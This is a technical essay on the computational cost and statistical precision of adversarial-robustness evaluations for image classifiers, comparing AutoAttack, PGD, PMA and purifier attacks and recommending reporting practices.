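AutoAttack runs 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 Square Attack queries on an image that survives all of its attacks. This takes 9,727 forward and backward passes, compared with 200 for one run of PGD-100.

Croce and Hein note that the running time depends on the model's robustness, and their results for the Engstrom ResNet-50 show how strongly. These are approximate pass counts for their 1,000 images:

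| Attack | Images it receives | Passes per image | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 634 | 200 | 127,000 |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 310 | up to 1,800 | up to 558,000 |
| FAB-T | about 277 | up to 2,727 | 755,000 |
| Square Attack | about 276 | up to 5,000 | 1,380,000 |

The total is about 2.8 million passes, and the 276 images that survive everything account for 95% of it. If A is clean accuracy and R is robust accuracy, the average cost per image is roughly

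$$C\approx 200A+9{,}527R.$$

AutoAttack needs about 150 passes per image on an undefended ResNet-50 with 76% clean accuracy, because APGD-CE succeeds on almost every image it attacks. It needs about 5,900 on a model with 78% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy. AutoAttack therefore exposes a bad defence quickly, but it is slowest on the models that researchers most want to measure precisely.

Purifiers take far more computation to test. Nie and colleagues gave a figure of 50 to 150 diffusion model evaluations per attack step for DiffPure. That matches a single purification, so averaging over 20 random draws multiplies it by 20. *ADBM* describes an attack on DiffPure with 200 attack steps, 20 draws and 100 denoising steps, or 400,000 evaluations per image. The same attack on a purifier with five denoising steps would need 20,000. *ADBM* also found that the number of denoising steps had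 little effect on DiffPure's robustness under this attack, so adding more mainly increases the computation the test needs.

Nie and colleagues tested on 512 images to save time, and this has since become a convention. *DiffAttack* also used a fixed random subset of that size and averaged its results over three seeds. A single run on 1,536 images would have taken about as long as those three runs and given a more precise estimate of robust accuracy. Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how much the results vary because of the attack's own randomness.

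### Cheaper attacks

Running a fast attack first can save time, because the images it breaks can skip the slower attacks. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) runs SDF, a quick search for the smallest change that fools the model, for at most 10 iterations before AutoAttack's four attacks. The combination ran up to twice as fast as AutoAttack, and it can't be much weaker because it keeps all four original attacks. The saving grew with the perturbation budget, since a larger budget lets SDF break more images. On a very robust model the saving should be small, because the images that survive SDF still go through all four attacks.

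*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) instead adapts the attack's starting directions to each model. Xie and colleagues compared this method with PMA on CIFAR-10, giving each attack 100 steps. The adaptive method left accuracy 0.5 to 2.8 points higher than PMA did, excluding one model whose row appears to repeat another's scores. The adaptive method may do better with more steps.

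PMA's advantage also depends on using its 100 steps in one long run. When Xie and colleagues split the steps among five restarts, the attack became weaker, and robust accuracy rose by 0.2 to 0.4 points on three ImageNet models. Their two-attack ensemble, PMA+, takes about a quarter of AutoAttack's time.

Liu, Peng and Tang proved that building an ensemble by repeatedly adding whichever attack breaks the most new images per step achieves at least 63% of the best possible success rate for the same number of steps. The guarantee covers only the candidate attacks and the images used to build the ensemble, so it doesn't bound the attack error on a new defence.

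### More images or a stronger attack?

More images reduce sampling error, and a stronger attack reduces attack error. If b is the attack error and p the score, the average squared error of a random-sample estimate is

$$b^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

The standard error from sampling n images equals the attack error b when n = p(1 − p)/b², where p is the score. For a score of 35% and an attack error of 4 points, n is about 140. With more images, attack error is the larger of the two, and even testing the whole validation set would leave the score 4 points too high. If the attack error is 0.3 points, the two errors are equal at about 25,000 images.

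DiffPure on CIFAR-10 is an example of why computing time may be better spent on a stronger attack than on more images. Its score fell 27.5 points, from 74.38% to 46.84%, when Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint gradients with better ones. On 512 random images, the higher score would have a 95% margin of error of 3.8 points, and testing all 10,000 images would only have reduced that margin to 0.9 points.

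For the Swin-B, it makes sense to use the time on more images rather than a stronger attack, because its ImageNet score is only 0.1 points higher under PMA, the weaker attack, than under AutoAttack. If the measured time ratio also holds on ImageNet, an evaluator can run PMA on 31,000 images in the time AutoAttack needs for 1,000. This would reduce the standard error of the estimated score on the full validation set from 1.6 points to about 0.2.

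This choice makes sense only if PMA is known to work nearly as well as AutoAttack on the model. For a new kind of defence, a sensible first step is to run several attacks on 100 or 200 images. If their results differ by many points, the remaining time should go into improving the attack.

### Combining PGD-100 with AutoAttack

An evaluator can also use a cheap attack on every image and a strong one on a few:

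1. Run PGD-100 on all N images.
2. Draw n of them at random and run AutoAttack on those that survived PGD-100.
3. Count the images in the sample that survived PGD-100 but fell to AutoAttack. Call this number k.
4. Subtract k/n from the PGD-100 score.

Let P be the share of all N images that survive PGD-100. The combined estimate is

$$\hat R=P-\frac{k}{n}.$$

Every image that survives PGD-100 either falls to AutoAttack or survives both attacks, so subtracting the share that falls leaves the share that survives both.

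Suppose 19,500 of 50,000 images survive PGD-100, which gives 39%. In a random sample of 1,000, AutoAttack breaks 40 of the survivors. The estimate is 39 − 4 = 35%. PGD-100 ran on the full set, so the only sampling error is in the 4-point correction:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.04\times0.96}{1{,}000}}\approx0.6\text{ points}.$$

Running AutoAttack alone on the same 1,000 images would give a standard error of 1.5 points. The combined method takes more computation because it also runs PGD-100 on all 50,000 images. At 63% clean accuracy, it takes roughly 10 million passes in total. With that many passes, AutoAttack alone could be run on about 2,800 images, giving a standard error of about 0.9 points.

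The advantage is much larger if the faster attack is nearly as strong as AutoAttack. PMA takes about as long as PGD-100, and if its gap to AutoAttack is 0.2 points, the standard error falls to about 0.14 points. The sample would then contain only about two images that AutoAttack breaks and PMA doesn't, so the evaluator should use a Wilson interval for the correction.

Published results for the Engstrom ResNet-50 suggest that the gap between its PGD and AutoAttack scores is more stable than the AutoAttack score itself. On two different sets of 1,000 images, the AutoAttack scores differed by 3.3 points (27.6% and 30.9%), while the gaps differed by 0.4 points (3.8 and 3.4). Subtracting either gap from MadryLab's PGD-100 score of 33.38% gives about 30%, close to the 29.22% AutoAttack score that RobustBench measured on 5,000 images. This is only a rough check, because the groups may have used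 different PGD settings and preprocessing.

Most importantly, the 1,000 images need to be a random sample of the images on which PGD-100 ran. If the evaluator picks images that PGD-100 almost broke, AutoAttack will break an unusually large share of them and the correction will be too big. If the sample is the first 1,000 files, the correction may apply only to fish and birds. The evaluator should draw the sample before looking at any results.

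The model, the preprocessing and the PGD settings must also be the same for the sample and the full set. A gap measured on another model can't be used, since the gaps for the three public ResNet-50s differ by almost two points. The estimate still includes AutoAttack's attack error. Its standard error is 0.6 points for the validation set and about 0.65 for new images of the same kind.

### When is it safe to stop early?

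An attack can skip the remaining steps on an image once it finds an adversarial example, because further successes don't change the score. This saves a lot of time on weak models and introduces no bias if the defence is deterministic. With a randomised defence, one success may be luck, so the evaluator has to purify and classify the altered image again.

Plain PGD can sometimes stop early on a surviving image too. If the model is deterministic and the step size is fixed, an attack that returns to exactly the same altered image will repeat the same cycle until its steps run out. *Stop Walking in Circles!* builds on this idea.

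Stopping the whole evaluation because the score looks good, however, biases the reported score upward. Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 500 images, and its score on the full set would be 35%. If the result is above 35%, the evaluator stops and reports it. Otherwise, they test another 500 images and report the score on all 1,000. About half of these evaluations stop early, with scores that are on average 1.7 points too high. The others are on average only 0.85 points too low, because including the second 500 images halves the average error from the first 500. Across all evaluations, the reported score is on average about 0.4 points too high.

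Repeated checks also produce false differences between models. If two defences are equally robust and the evaluator tests for a significant difference after every 100 images up to 1,000, the chance of finding one at some point is about 19% instead of 5%.

Discarding images whose attacks don't finish within a time limit can make the score too low. Images that the model still classifies correctly under attack take the longest to test, so many of them are among those discarded. The evaluator should fix the number of images in advance. If time runs out anyway, counting the unfinished images as correctly classified keeps the score an upper bound on robust accuracy for that sample.

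### What a report needs to contain

The table lists what a reader needs to check a robustness score and applies the list to the revised version of Xie and colleagues' paper, which cites work from as late as 2025.

| Information | Why a reader needs it | Xie and colleagues, ImageNet tests |
|---|---|---|
| Budget, norm and pixel scale | To detect scale mistakes | 4/255, L-infinity, values from 0 to 1 |
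| Attack version and settings | To repeat the attack | Full settings for PMA; no step size for ordinary PGD and no AutoAttack version |
| Model weights and preprocessing | To reproduce clean accuracy | Models from RobustBench; no resizing or cropping details |
| Number of images, how the evaluator chose them, and their file names | To judge bias and reuse the images | "ImageNet-1k test set", with no count or file names |
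| Counts as well as percentages | To recalculate the score and its margin | Percentages only |
| Intervals, with the source of variation | To judge sampling error | None |
| Result for each image under each attack | To compare models image by image | None |

Xie and colleagues describe their own attack well and report the graphics card and batch size behind their timings. Most of what they leave out concerns the images. Their AutoAttack scores for ten models are on average 3.4 points lower than those on the ARES-Bench images. With file names and preprocessing details, another group could find out how much of that difference comes from the choice of images.

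Readers can find many missing settings in a paper's code. *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) links to replication code for all its experiments on face-recognition models. But code doesn't replace the results for each image, because rerunning a strong attack may take days. For 1,000 images, those results fit in a small text file, with one line per image giving the file name, the correct label, the prediction without an attack and the outcome of each attack. Anyone can use that file to calculate a confidence interval, run McNemar's test against another model or add the successes of a new attack. The altered images take up about 150 megabytes at 224 by 224 pixels before compression, and publishing them too lets readers check that the attack stayed within its budget.
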